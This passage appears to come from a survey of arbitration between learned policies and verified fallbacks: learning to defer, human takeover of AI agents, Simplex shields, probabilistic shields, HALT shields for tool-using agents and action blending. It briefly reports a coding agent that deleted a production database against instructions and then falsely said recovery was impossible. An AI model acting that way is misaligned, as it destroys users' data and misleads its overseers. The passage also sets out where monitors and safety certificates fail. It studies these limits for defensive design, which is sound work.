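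In both scenarios, however, training only the arbiter around a fixed machine worked about as well as training both. Training the machine too made a clear difference only in the third scenario, where the human failed to notice cars when taking over. The fixed machine could not recognise stones, so its arbiter called in the human to avoid one, and the human steered into a car. With joint training, the machine kept control in the same place. The case for joint training therefore depends on how much handovers disturb people, which cannot be measured in simulation. Joint training also gives the machine little practice in the states the human usually handles, which is a weakness if the human becomes unavailable.

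### Deferring single cases

In many tasks, such as classifying skin images in a clinic, one decision does not affect which case comes next. The future-cost term in the recursion is then the same for both choices, so the arbiter only has to compare immediate costs. Researchers call this one-step problem *learning to defer*.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. For an input x with true label y, let h(x) be the machine's answer and m the expert's. The arbiter sets r(x) = 1 to defer and 0 otherwise, and the aim is to minimise the expected number of errors:

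E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}].

The best machine answers with the most probable label, and the best arbiter defers when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over labels k of P(y = k | x).

The system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about the case. A fixed threshold on the machine's confidence is not enough, because the expert's accuracy also matters. If the machine's confidence in a diagnosis is 60%, deferring helps when the doctor is right about 75% of similar images, but not when the doctor is right about 50%. Engineers often add a "defer" output to the classifier and train it to be higher on cases that the expert got right.

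Asking an expert can be more valuable than the expert's raw accuracy suggests. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecast may not be worth the fee to a system that uses it unchanged, but it is worth the fee to a system that has learned to subtract the bias. On four test streams, the paper's method had lower total costs, including fees, than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

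### Experts who tire, change or fall behind

The standard rule assumes that the expert's accuracy stays the same. But in a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, cited by Mou and colleagues, specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues let the expert's probability of being right depend on time. A recurrent network uses the position in the session and whether the expert's last checked answer was correct to estimate when to defer to the expert. They tested the system on image classification, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first simulated expert, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second, and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third.

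The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, although with 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance. Withholding all feedback about the expert lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the improvement came from knowing how a session usually goes. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. They also found gains on chest X-rays, but they exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the differences between methods clearer, so the size of that gain doesn't predict the gain in a hospital.

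In that model the expert tires at the same rate whatever the arbiter does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who tires only from the cases the arbiter hands over, which makes deferral a sequential problem again. Suppose that deferring a case raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points but lowers the expert's accuracy by 1 point on each of the next 20 cases they receive. The arbiter should then keep the case, even though the expert would handle it better.

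The state in this model includes the number of cases the expert has already handled. The expert's accuracy rises during warm-up and then falls with fatigue. One simulated expert starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. A reinforcement learner maximises accuracy while keeping the human's share of cases between two limits. Zhang and colleagues found that it beat earlier deferral methods on their test datasets at every level of human involvement. However, the fatigue curves are simulated, and experts in the model recover only between sessions, not during breaks within one.

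A busy expert also makes people wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can send questions to a queue of human experts. A wrong answer costs c_e, a deferral costs c_exp, and each waiting question costs c_hold per round. The best arbiter defers when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

τ_t(b) = 1 − M_t(b)/c_e,

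where b is the number of questions waiting and M_t(b) is the full cost of adding one more, including the extra delay for later questions. In their experiments c_e = 1, c_exp = 0.25 and c_hold = 0.03, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. Without any queue, the threshold would be 75%. In the last round it works out at 69% with an empty queue and 35% with four questions waiting. A question that deserves an expert in the morning may therefore not deserve one in the afternoon.

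The arbiter must learn the model's accuracy as it goes, but it observes whether an answer was right only when it defers. If an early estimate is too high, the arbiter stops deferring and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. Pessimism here has the same effect as optimism about a rarely used driver, because both favour choices that produce data. They prove that regret grows no faster than √(KT) for K confidence levels, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

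Saketos and colleagues tested the method with Qwen language models, measuring confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On medical questions, unanimous answers from the larger model were right only 79% of the time, and treating the confidence score as accurate produced 20 to 65 times the regret of their best variant. They assume that the experts are always right, so their results don't cover experts who make more mistakes as the queue grows.

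*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows both the available experts and their reliability to change over time, with feedback only on the chosen answer. Under assumptions about the loss and the class of scoring rules, its regret bound after T cases grows like T^(2/3), or like √T under a further condition on the scores. For a million cases, the bounds are about 10,000 and 1,000 units of regret, ignoring constants.

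### AI agents whose errors cluster

When an AI agent makes a mistake on a long task, that mistake can make another more likely. If a coding agent misreads a failing test, it may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit can mislead it further. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* when a supervisor should take over in response to such errors, and when to hand control back.

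Their evidence that errors cluster comes from real agent logs. They compared two ways of predicting errors, one using the history of earlier errors and the other using only context, such as the type of task. They measured the difference in nats, a unit of log-likelihood. A gain of one nat means the observed record is about 2.7 times as probable under the better model.

On 78 held-out sessions with 52 errors from AgentLogs, a collection of coding-agent sessions, using the history improved predictions of when errors occurred by 10.0 nats (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). In ODCV-Bench, where agents perform tasks with competing objectives, the gain was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0). About 30 in every 1,000 decisions were failures, so the gain was only about 0.14 nats per failure.

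This evidence is modest because Yan and colleagues describe the analyses as exploratory, the labels for AgentLogs are provisional, and the intervals leave out uncertainty in the labels and the earlier search for a good model. Errors may cluster because they trigger further errors or because some sessions are harder in ways the context variables miss. Recent errors would be a useful warning in either case, but checking the agent's work can stop one error from leading to others only in the first.

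The control model assumes that they do. It uses a Hawkes process, in which each past error temporarily raises the rate of new ones:

λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ_j Σ_k φ_ij(t − t_jk).

λ_i is the current rate of errors of type i, μ_i the background rate, and t_jk the time of the k-th past error of type j. The function φ_ij gives the effect of that error, which fades with time. The two types are false beliefs about the project and invalid actions.

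Checking reduces the number of errors triggered by past errors, but not the background rate. If each error triggers 0.6 further errors on average, one initial error leads to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 errors in total. If checking halves that number to 0.3, the total falls to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4.

The supervisor chooses how much to check while in control, and sets a rate of switching rather than a fixed time. At a rate of two per hour, the average wait is 30 minutes, and the chance of a switch within 10 minutes is 28%. The objective rewards progress and final quality, and penalizes work, checking, instability and handovers. Yan and colleagues' learning algorithm receives the project's state, the current controller and a fading memory of past errors.

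All the results about control are synthetic. In the table, higher values are better.

| Who controls the project | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching with error memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without error memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human throughout | – | −96.0 |
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

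When the AI starts, learned switching with memory closes about 93% of the gap between leaving the AI in charge and the approximate optimum. When the human starts, learned switching without memory does worse than leaving the human in charge, so a poorly trained arbiter can be worse than no switching. Of the eight learning methods that Yan and colleagues tried, only the one in the top row did better than leaving the human in charge in this case.

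The best division of work depends heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started, the human was in control 46% of the time in the basic setting, 0.9% when errors triggered each other half as strongly, and 74% when they did so one and a half times as strongly. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of its basic value cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. Higher switching fees made whoever started more likely to stay in control, as in the example with calm and busy roads. Before using such a policy, an organisation would have to measure how strongly its agent's errors trigger each other and how much checking helps, and the logs do not provide either measurement.

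The model also assumes that the supervisor notices errors promptly. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Yan and colleagues treat permissions and separate environments as the first protection against such errors, and do not model immediate overrides.

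## Letting a verified fallback overrule the learned policy

An overruling arbiter checks each command the learned policy proposes and executes it only if a verified fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. It doesn't need to estimate how well the learned policy will do, as a switching arbiter must before handing that policy control.

### Simplex, shields and safety filters

Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and Sha described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has verified with a simple, verifiable one, and control passes to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe region, as Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues explain in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). Researchers who work with Markov decision processes call a similar mechanism a *shield*,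 and control engineers call it a *safety filter*. A Simplex system usually leaves the fallback in charge for a while, whereas a shield or filter can replace a single command. The steps are otherwise the same:

1. The learned policy proposes an action a_L.
2. The monitor predicts the next state under every disturbance that the model allows.
3. If all the predicted states lie in the safe set Ω, the system executes a_L.
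4. If any of them lies outside Ω, the system executes the fallback's action instead.

A designer can also give the learned policy the list of permitted actions before it chooses, which is convenient when the policy trains with the filter on.

### Why the system stays safe

Let f(s, a, w) be the next state after action a in state s, where w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a known set W. The proof needs two facts:

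- **Fallback:** for every s in Ω, the fallback's action a_F gives f(s, a_F, w) ∈ Ω for every w in W.
- **Monitor:** if the monitor passes an action a in state s, then f(s, a, w) ∈ Ω for every w in W.

The system starts in Ω. Suppose it is still in Ω at step t. If the monitor passes a_L, the next state is in Ω by the second fact. If the monitor rejects a_L, the fallback acts, and the next state is in Ω by the first fact. By induction, the system never leaves Ω.

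The argument doesn't depend on any property of the learned policy, which may be badly trained, broken or under an attacker's control. The monitor can reject safe actions, which reduces performance, but it must never pass an unsafe one.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second. Its fallback is full braking at 5 m/s², which stops the car in v²/10 metres. The safe set therefore contains the states with d ≥ v²/10. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop.

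The monitor checks a command every half second. Suppose the learned policy outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the car will have travelled 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reached 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 21²/10 = 44.1 m, so the monitor must require 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m of clear road.

A monitor that compared the distance to the wall only with the current stopping distance would allow the command at 45 m. Half a second later, the car would have 34.75 m left and need 44.1 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at almost 10 m/s even under full braking.

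The distance required depends on the command:

| Command for the next half second | Distance required at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 54.35 m |
| Hold the speed | 50 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 45.85 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² (fallback) | 40 m |

The last row confirms the first fact in the proof for this speed, because full braking is possible from every distance in the safe set and keeps the car inside that set.

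The guarantee depends on four assumptions, and the same car shows what happens when each one fails.

**The guarantee assumes that the model is correct.** On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, a car that accelerates with exactly 54.35 m left will hit the wall at 9.4 m/s. Bansal and colleagues also assume that all sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, though their guarantee still holds if obstacles move away.

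**The monitor is on time.** If the fallback can take over only after 0.6 s, the car needs 57.3 m before it may accelerate. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a mobile robot. Its decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which was under a tenth of the control period but almost 150 times the average. The proof depends on the true worst case, and the longest time in a test is only an estimate of that.

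**The fallback works.** If the brakes fail, the monitor's calculation is irrelevant.

**The system starts in the safe set.** If the car is already 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s when somebody switches the filter on, full braking reduces the impact but cannot prevent it.

### Replacing a command or correcting it

A filter is *least restrictive* if it intervenes only when the system would otherwise leave the largest possible safe set. To find that set, engineers compute a safety margin M(s). Let g(s) be the current distance from failure, which for the car is the distance to the wall. M(s) is the smallest value that g will ever take if the system acts as safely as possible from now on:

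M(s) = min{g(s), max over a of M(f(s, a))}.

The largest safe set contains the states with M(s) ≥ 0. For the car, M(s) = d − v²/10, which is the space left after an emergency stop.

When a command would leave this set, the simplest response is to replace it with the fallback's action. Another is to change it as little as possible. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, use a filter that picks the action closest to the human's command, subject to a condition that amounts to

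M(s′) ≥ ηM(s), with η between 0 and 1.

The margin can then shrink only by a fixed fraction at each step. Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the driver keeps asking to accelerate at 2 m/s². With η = 0.5, the two responses give these accelerations:

| Time | Replacement | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | +2 m/s² | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 s | −5 m/s² | −2.4 m/s² |
| 1 to 1.5 s | −5 m/s² | −3.6 m/s² |

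Replacement leaves the driver in full control for longer, then switches from acceleration to full braking in one step. The smallest correction begins earlier and increases gradually.

Oh and colleagues compared the two filters with 83 drivers in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant drove the Silverstone circuit for five minutes without help, ten minutes with the smallest correction (29 people), replacement (29) or no filter (25), and then another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, they learned only that they might receive AI assistance. The groups had similar driving experience, and both filters used the same monitor.

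The smallest correction was active for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for replacement, but it changed the driver's commands less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305 (each command runs from −1 to 1). Drivers using the smallest correction felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those using replacement. They also left the track significantly less often than drivers with no filter. Failure rates under the two filters did not differ significantly, so the evidence favours the smallest correction for driver experience but does not show that it is safer. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with the other car, and lap times did not differ significantly.

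The study doesn't test the proof, because its monitor was a neural network. Exact methods for computing M can handle at most about six continuous variables, and this task had 133 inputs, so Oh and colleagues trained a network on 12.8 million simulated steps to estimate M. They say that any theoretical guarantee depends on the validity of what the network learned. If it overestimates the margin in some states, the monitor can pass a fatal command there. Other researchers treat such a network as an untrusted fallback and use a model at run time to check whether its planned actions would keep the system safe. This restores a guarantee but requires the model that the network was meant to replace.

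Filters can also switch rapidly back and forth. If the driver in the example keeps the accelerator down, the replacement filter brakes the car from 21 to 6 m/s, allows half a second of acceleration, and then brakes again. Jäger and colleagues warn that such chattering degrades performance and wears out actuators. Engineers can reduce it by requiring a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away, or by keeping the fallback in control for a minimum time. The safety proof still holds with either change, because the fallback may act in any state of the safe set. Engineers can also mix the two controllers' commands smoothly, but the mixture needs its own safety proof.

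### Fallbacks that are too cautious

A least-restrictive filter can still intervene far too often if its monitor has little information about the situation. Perception Simplex, an earlier system by some of the same researchers as *Synergistic Simplex*, runs a simple geometric detector on laser measurements alongside a learned driving model. The detector provably finds any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learned model misses an obstacle, the car brakes to a full stop. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car may also stop for an obstacle in the next lane.

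Bansal and colleagues add two links between the learned model and the safety layer. The first lets the safety layer respond to a rejected command by sending the learned planner the violated constraint, such as an obstacle's position, and requesting a new command. The monitor checks the new command the same way, and the fallback acts if that command also fails. This adds a third case to the proof but no new assumption about the learned planner.

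The second link gives the safety layer the learned model's estimate of where the lanes are. The layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues tested this link in a driving simulator, with ten runs per condition. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying commands the learned model had given on an empty road.

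| System | Crashes, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car never finished the route under either safety system, because a run ended when the car stopped. In a separate test of the first link in another simulator, the planner found a way round in time to finish 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested the two links together, because the learned model in the first simulator cannot accept constraints.

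The second link lets a fault in the learned model reach the safety layer. Suppose that lane detection fails and the learned model also misses an obstacle. Suppose also that the lane fault has a 50% chance of causing an accident directly and a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, and that the missed obstacle has an 80% chance of causing an accident if the safety layer doesn't protect against it. In Bansal and colleagues' model, the chance of an accident is then 90% without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex if lane faults can't mislead it, and 70% if they can.

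They argue that the original guarantee still holds because it only ever covered cases where an obstacle is missed and everything else works. They also prohibit the safety layer from using anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, since one fault could then disable both. But they define independence only by whether one function's output feeds into the other. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so low sun could make both fail at once. The guarantee doesn't cover that case, which may be more common than the word "independent" suggests.

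Another way to reduce caution is to have more than one fallback. If braking keeps the car safe from every state in Ω₁, and swerving into an empty lane keeps it safe from every state in Ω₂, then the car can be kept safe from any state in either set, so the monitor can pass more commands. Jäger and colleagues use this idea for their robot. They compute regions for several verified controllers in advance and combine the relevant ones at run time. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and on a physical robot it protected a controller trained to imitate demonstrations.

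A filter's caution can also depend on how it models other people. If it allows for anything another driver could physically do, it will hardly ever permit overtaking, because the other car could always swerve. Oh and colleagues therefore did not treat the opponent as hostile when training their monitor, and they accept that this rules out an absolute guarantee against collisions.

### When some risk is acceptable

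On a slippery floor, every useful action may carry some risk, so the designer sets a limit, such as a 5% chance of ever reaching a bad state. A shield that tolerates no risk can guarantee safety without interfering with any safe policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can do both.

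The proof uses a small example. A coin toss sends a robot into room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that destroys the robot, and the limit is a 50% chance of destruction. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always destroys the robot. In room 1, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room 2. If the shield allows the bad exit in both rooms, it fails to guarantee safety, and if it blocks the bad exit in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

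Some earlier probabilistic shields evaluate each action separately and block it if it is much riskier than the safest one available. The small risks they allow can add up. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, an agent using one such shield reached a bad state with probability 47.9%, the same as with no shield.

Heck and colleagues instead build a shield gradually. It first allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of choices and permit each new one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, the shield permits the bad exit in whichever room comes first in the log and keeps blocking the other. In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit, the resulting shield allowed 65.6% of a reckless agent's actions, against 20.7% for a zero-tolerance shield. The shield can also come to permit more actions while the system is running,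 but only between episodes. If it could change mid-episode, it could permit the bad exit in whichever room the robot was in, and the total risk would be 100%.

The agent can also state in advance where it plans to take risks. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the agent carries a risk budget and divides it among the possible next states. The probability-weighted average of the new budgets may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its unavoidable risk. The robot could assign a budget of 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the reverse. This shield guarantees that the agent stays within the risk limit and still allows the best safe policy, up to a small approximation error. The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because it concerns shields that receive no such plan from the agent.

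These methods assume that the designer knows the probabilities. If an action has caused no accident in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but at 95% confidence the true risk could be as high as 3%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes intervals for the probabilities and protects against the worst values inside them. On three simulated tasks, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples, while the interval-based shields met it. With little data, the interval-based shields led to lower reward, and sometimes there was too little data to build one at all.

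Even a valid limit may permit a lot of harm. A 1% risk per drive allows an average of ten accidents in 1,000 drives.

### Halting as the default for AI agents

An AI agent that uses software tools can cause irreversible harm, for example by deleting a database or sending a payment. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place a shield between the agent and its tools. The fallback is an action called HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

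A language model's state is its entire transcript, which is too large to analyse. Baheri and Wei reduce it to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether it is inside a protected directory. For each combination of facts, the shield lists the permitted types of tool call. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, the system can either halt at once or block the call and ask the agent again. In the tests with language models, the system halted when the shield blocked a fourth call in a row.

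The shield's certificate is an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm within a task of fixed length. Let R_k(s) be the limit when k calls remain. It is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 once the agent has halted. Otherwise,

R_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ_{s′} q(s′)R_{k−1}(s′).

C(s, a) contains all outcome probabilities consistent with the logs at the chosen confidence. The first maximum covers anything the agent might do within the shield, and the second covers errors in the estimates. Because the calculation doesn't depend on a particular agent, a company can replace its language model without recomputing the certificate. This holds only if the tools respond the same way to every caller and the chosen facts capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next.

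The calculation needs a lot of data for any call that might be harmful. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, harmless and irreversible, and all 1,000 logged uses were harmless. With 50 combinations of state and call to estimate at 95% confidence, the calculated risk is still about 6% per use. If the agent may make the call 20 times in one task, the upper limit on the risk for the whole task is 72%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 15 million logged uses.

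The certificate therefore relies heavily on engineers to list the possible outcomes of each call. A call adds no risk of its own if, according to the list, it cannot lead directly to irreversible harm. If the list omits an outcome that can happen, the guarantee fails.

In a file-system test, the shield remained valid against a hazard absent from the logs, while a method using simple estimates certified the system as safe and then failed. No unsafe outcomes occurred in 1,050 episodes with seven controllers, six built on language models with downloadable weights. If the episodes were independent and equally risky, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of unsafe outcomes of up to about 0.3%.

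Halting is a convenient fallback because it needs no skill, but Baheri and Wei have to assume that it is always possible and safe. That assumption is reasonable for an agent reading files, but an agent that has taken a hospital's booking system offline for an upgrade cannot safely stop halfway. It needs a fallback that restores the old version, and engineers have to verify that procedure as they would a braking routine.

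### Safe systems that fail at the task

A shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero. Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless", so they try to design shields that keep the calls the task needs most. The invariance proof does not include reward, so it also holds for a car that stays parked.

In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026), a small drone with a safety filter stayed safe but failed to carry out its assigned task. It succeeded with a filter for the complete task specification.

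A filter extended in this way must do more than reject actions that make the task impossible, as a simple counterexample from So and colleagues shows. A system can move to state 0 or state 1 at every step, and its task is to reach state 1 eventually. Staying in state 0 never makes the task impossible, so a filter with only this rule would let the system stay there forever. They solve the problem by adding a timer, so that the system has to finish before a deadline.

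A filter also does nothing about harms its designers left out. If its only constraint is the distance to obstacles, it may stop a car on a railway crossing, where the fallback creates the danger. The problem is harder when the actions are words. *Human-AI Safety* describes a chatbot that advises a child to heat food in a bowl, and the child then puts a metal bowl in the microwave. To prevent this, the filter needs a constraint about metal in microwaves and a model of what the child will do next. Nobody can write out every constraint of this kind by hand.

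## Blending actions and limiting the loss

A blending arbiter executes the weighted average (1 − w)a_D + wa_L, where a_D is the default's action, a_L is the learned policy's action, and w is the trust weight on the learned policy. When w is between 0 and 1, the result can be worse than following either policy alone.

### When the average is worse than both policies

Suppose a car approaches a fallen tree. The default steers 10 degrees to the left of it and the learned policy 10 degrees to the right. Either command would avoid the tree, but averaging them with w = 0.5 steers the car straight into it. Picking one at random, as in Jansen and colleagues' mixture, avoids the average. But if the arbiter picks again every half second, the car can swerve left, then right, and still hit the tree, so the arbiter has to choose one side and keep to it.

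Blending can also make a system unstable. Let x be a machine's deviation from its target, and suppose the next deviation is x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the control action. The default u = −0.7x leaves 0.5x, so it halves the deviation at every step. The learned policy u = 0.1x leaves 1.3x. The blend gives

x′ = (0.5 + 0.8w)x,

which shrinks only if w is below 0.625. At w = 0.5, a deviation of 1 falls to 0.12 after 20 steps. At w = 0.75 it grows to 6.7.

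The learned policy in this example is unstable by itself. When the state is a single number, a blend of two stable linear policies is always stable, because its growth factor lies between theirs. With two numbers, x and y, that is no longer true:

- Default: x′ = 0.5x + 4y and y′ = 0.5y
- Learned policy: x′ = 0.5x and y′ = 4x + 0.5y
- Equal blend: x′ = 0.5x + 2y and y′ = 2x + 0.5y

Under the default, y decays on its own and x then decays too. Under the learned policy, the order is reversed. In the blend, x and y keep adding to each other, and if both start at 1, they grow 2.5-fold at every step. Even a weight of 0.02 on the learned policy makes this system unstable.

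*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for linear systems with at least two state variables, all of which the controller can push independently. For any weight strictly between 0 and 1, and any linear default except one that multiplies every state variable by the same factor, there is a second linear policy that is stable alone but makes the blend unstable. The stability of both policies therefore does not guarantee that the blend is stable, though the result does not establish how common such second policies are.

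The remedy is to let the learned policy's weight only decrease. It starts at 1 and drops by at least a fixed amount per step until it reaches zero or the system reaches its target. With a drop of 0.01, the default acts alone after at most 100 steps. The state then converges to the target, provided that the default's linear model leaves out only a small part of the real dynamics. This guarantee concerns the long run, and the state could still move far from the target during blending. If a deviation grew 2.5-fold per step, ten steps of blending would magnify it almost 10,000 times before the default took over.

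Li and colleagues tested the method on electric-car charging, using records from a real garage. They trained the learned policy on data from May to August 2019, before the pandemic changed when people charged their cars. The table gives average total rewards.

| Test period | Learned policy alone | Blend with a falling weight |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 |
| February to May 2020 | 766 | 840 |
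| May to August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 |

The blend earned 7% less while conditions resembled the training data and 27% more in 2021. The comparison doesn't include the default alone, which might have produced some or all of the 2021 gain without blending.

### Blending forecasts

Blending is much safer when the two policies react to the state in the same way and differ only in what they forecast. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, study this case. The system is

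x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + d_t,

where A and B are known matrices and d_t is a disturbance, such as wind, that may be as unfavourable as possible. The cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the states and actions. Before the start, a learned model supplies forecasts d̂_t of all the disturbances, and nobody knows how good they are. The controller is

u_t = −Kx_t − wG Σ_{τ≥t} (Fᵀ)^{τ−t} P d̂_τ.

The first term is the default, which would be optimal without disturbances. The second corrects for the disturbances the model predicts. F = A − BK describes how the state evolves under the default. Its powers shrink, so more distant forecasts affect the action less. P measures the future penalty for a deviation, and G converts the sum into an action.

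For example, suppose a boat has to stay near a buoy. It is x metres away, its motor moves it by u metres per step, and the current moves it by d metres, so x′ = x + u + d. Each step costs x² + u². With a constant forecast d̂, the controller works out as

u = −0.618x − wd̂.

The default pushes back only after the boat has drifted, while the forecast lets the motor cancel the current in advance. The weight w changes only the push based on the forecast, so the boat is stable for every w.

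If the true current is 1 metre per step, the lowest possible cost is 1 per step, because the motor must at least cancel the current. The table gives the long-run cost as a multiple of that minimum.

| Trust weight w | Forecast correct (1 m) | Forecast in the wrong direction (−1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 11.47 |

These multiples are for one current, whereas consistency and robustness are worst cases over all disturbances. Let ε be the total forecast error, a weighted sum of squares, and let κ(ε) be the worst ratio J(π_C, I)/OPT(I) over all instances I with that error. Consistency is κ(0), and robustness is the largest value of κ(ε) over all ε.

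Li and colleagues prove that

κ(ε) ≤ 1 + 2h · min{ w²ε/OPT + (1 − w)²/C, 1/C + w²S/OPT }.

Here h and C are constants of the system, and S measures the size of the forecasts. With perfect forecasts, the bound is 1 + 2h(1 − w)²/C, which falls to 1 at full trust (w = 1). The second expression in the braces does not contain ε, so it limits the cost no matter how wrong the forecasts are.

The trade-off comes from the part of the disturbance that the controller fails to cancel, d − wd̂. If e = d̂ − d is the forecast error, then

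d − wd̂ = (1 − w)d − we.

Trusting the forecast more cancels more of the real disturbance but also introduces more of the forecast error. The extra cost depends on the square of the sum of the uncancelled disturbance and the introduced error.

The robustness bound also contains S/OPT, which can be very large. If the water is calm and the boat starts at the buoy, the optimal cost is zero, and any trust in a false forecast makes the ratio infinite. Li and colleagues assume OPT is positive, but it could still be tiny.

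### Tuning the weight from past errors

Since the forecast error is unknown in advance, Li and colleagues also tune w during the run. At each step they choose the weight that would have minimised the extra cost so far, which amounts to a least-squares fit of the real disturbances to the forecasts. If the boat's model always forecasts 2 metres and the current is always 1, the fitted weight is 0.5 and the correction becomes exact. The bound for this method is

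κ(ε) ≤ 1 + 2hε/(OPT + Cε) + a variation term.

The middle term levels off at 2h/C as the error grows. The variation term grows with the square of how much the disturbances and forecasts change over the run. If a forecast is reliable in the morning but useless in the afternoon, the fitted weight will be too high for much of the afternoon. In simulations of robot tracking and car charging, the tuned weight did nearly as well as the best of several fixed weights chosen with hindsight.

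Li's Learning-Augmented Control, or LAC, has no variation term in its bound and also handles nonlinear systems with constraints. It works as follows:

1. The model forecasts the next k disturbances. The default has its own nominal forecast, usually zero.
2. The controller averages the two forecasts with weight w, plans k steps ahead, and executes the first action of the plan.
3. After k steps, the true disturbances are known. The controller calculates how the squared error of the averaged forecast changes with w, and moves w a little in the direction that reduces it.

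The update is

w_t = w_{t−k} − β · (slope of the squared error at w_{t−k}),

cut off at 0 and 1. In a one-step version for the boat, with w = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a correct forecast of 1 metre raises the weight to 0.55. A forecast in the wrong direction lowers it to 0.35. Trust therefore falls faster than it rises.

Li proves that LAC always finds a plan that satisfies the constraints. But the proof assumes that any action safe under one possible disturbance is safe under all of them, which is a strong assumption near the edge of a safe set.

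For linear systems, let m be the smallest total squared error that any single fixed weight could have achieved over the run. If enough steps have disturbances, the cost ratio of LAC is at most 1 plus a constant times m/OPT, plus terms that vanish as the run gets longer. Li gives a lower bound of the same form, so the result is tight up to constants when the controller can push every state variable independently. The lower bound is stated for any policy, but its proof covers only blends with a fixed weight. A weight that changes during the run can do better if the forecasts are good in one half of the run and bad in the other.

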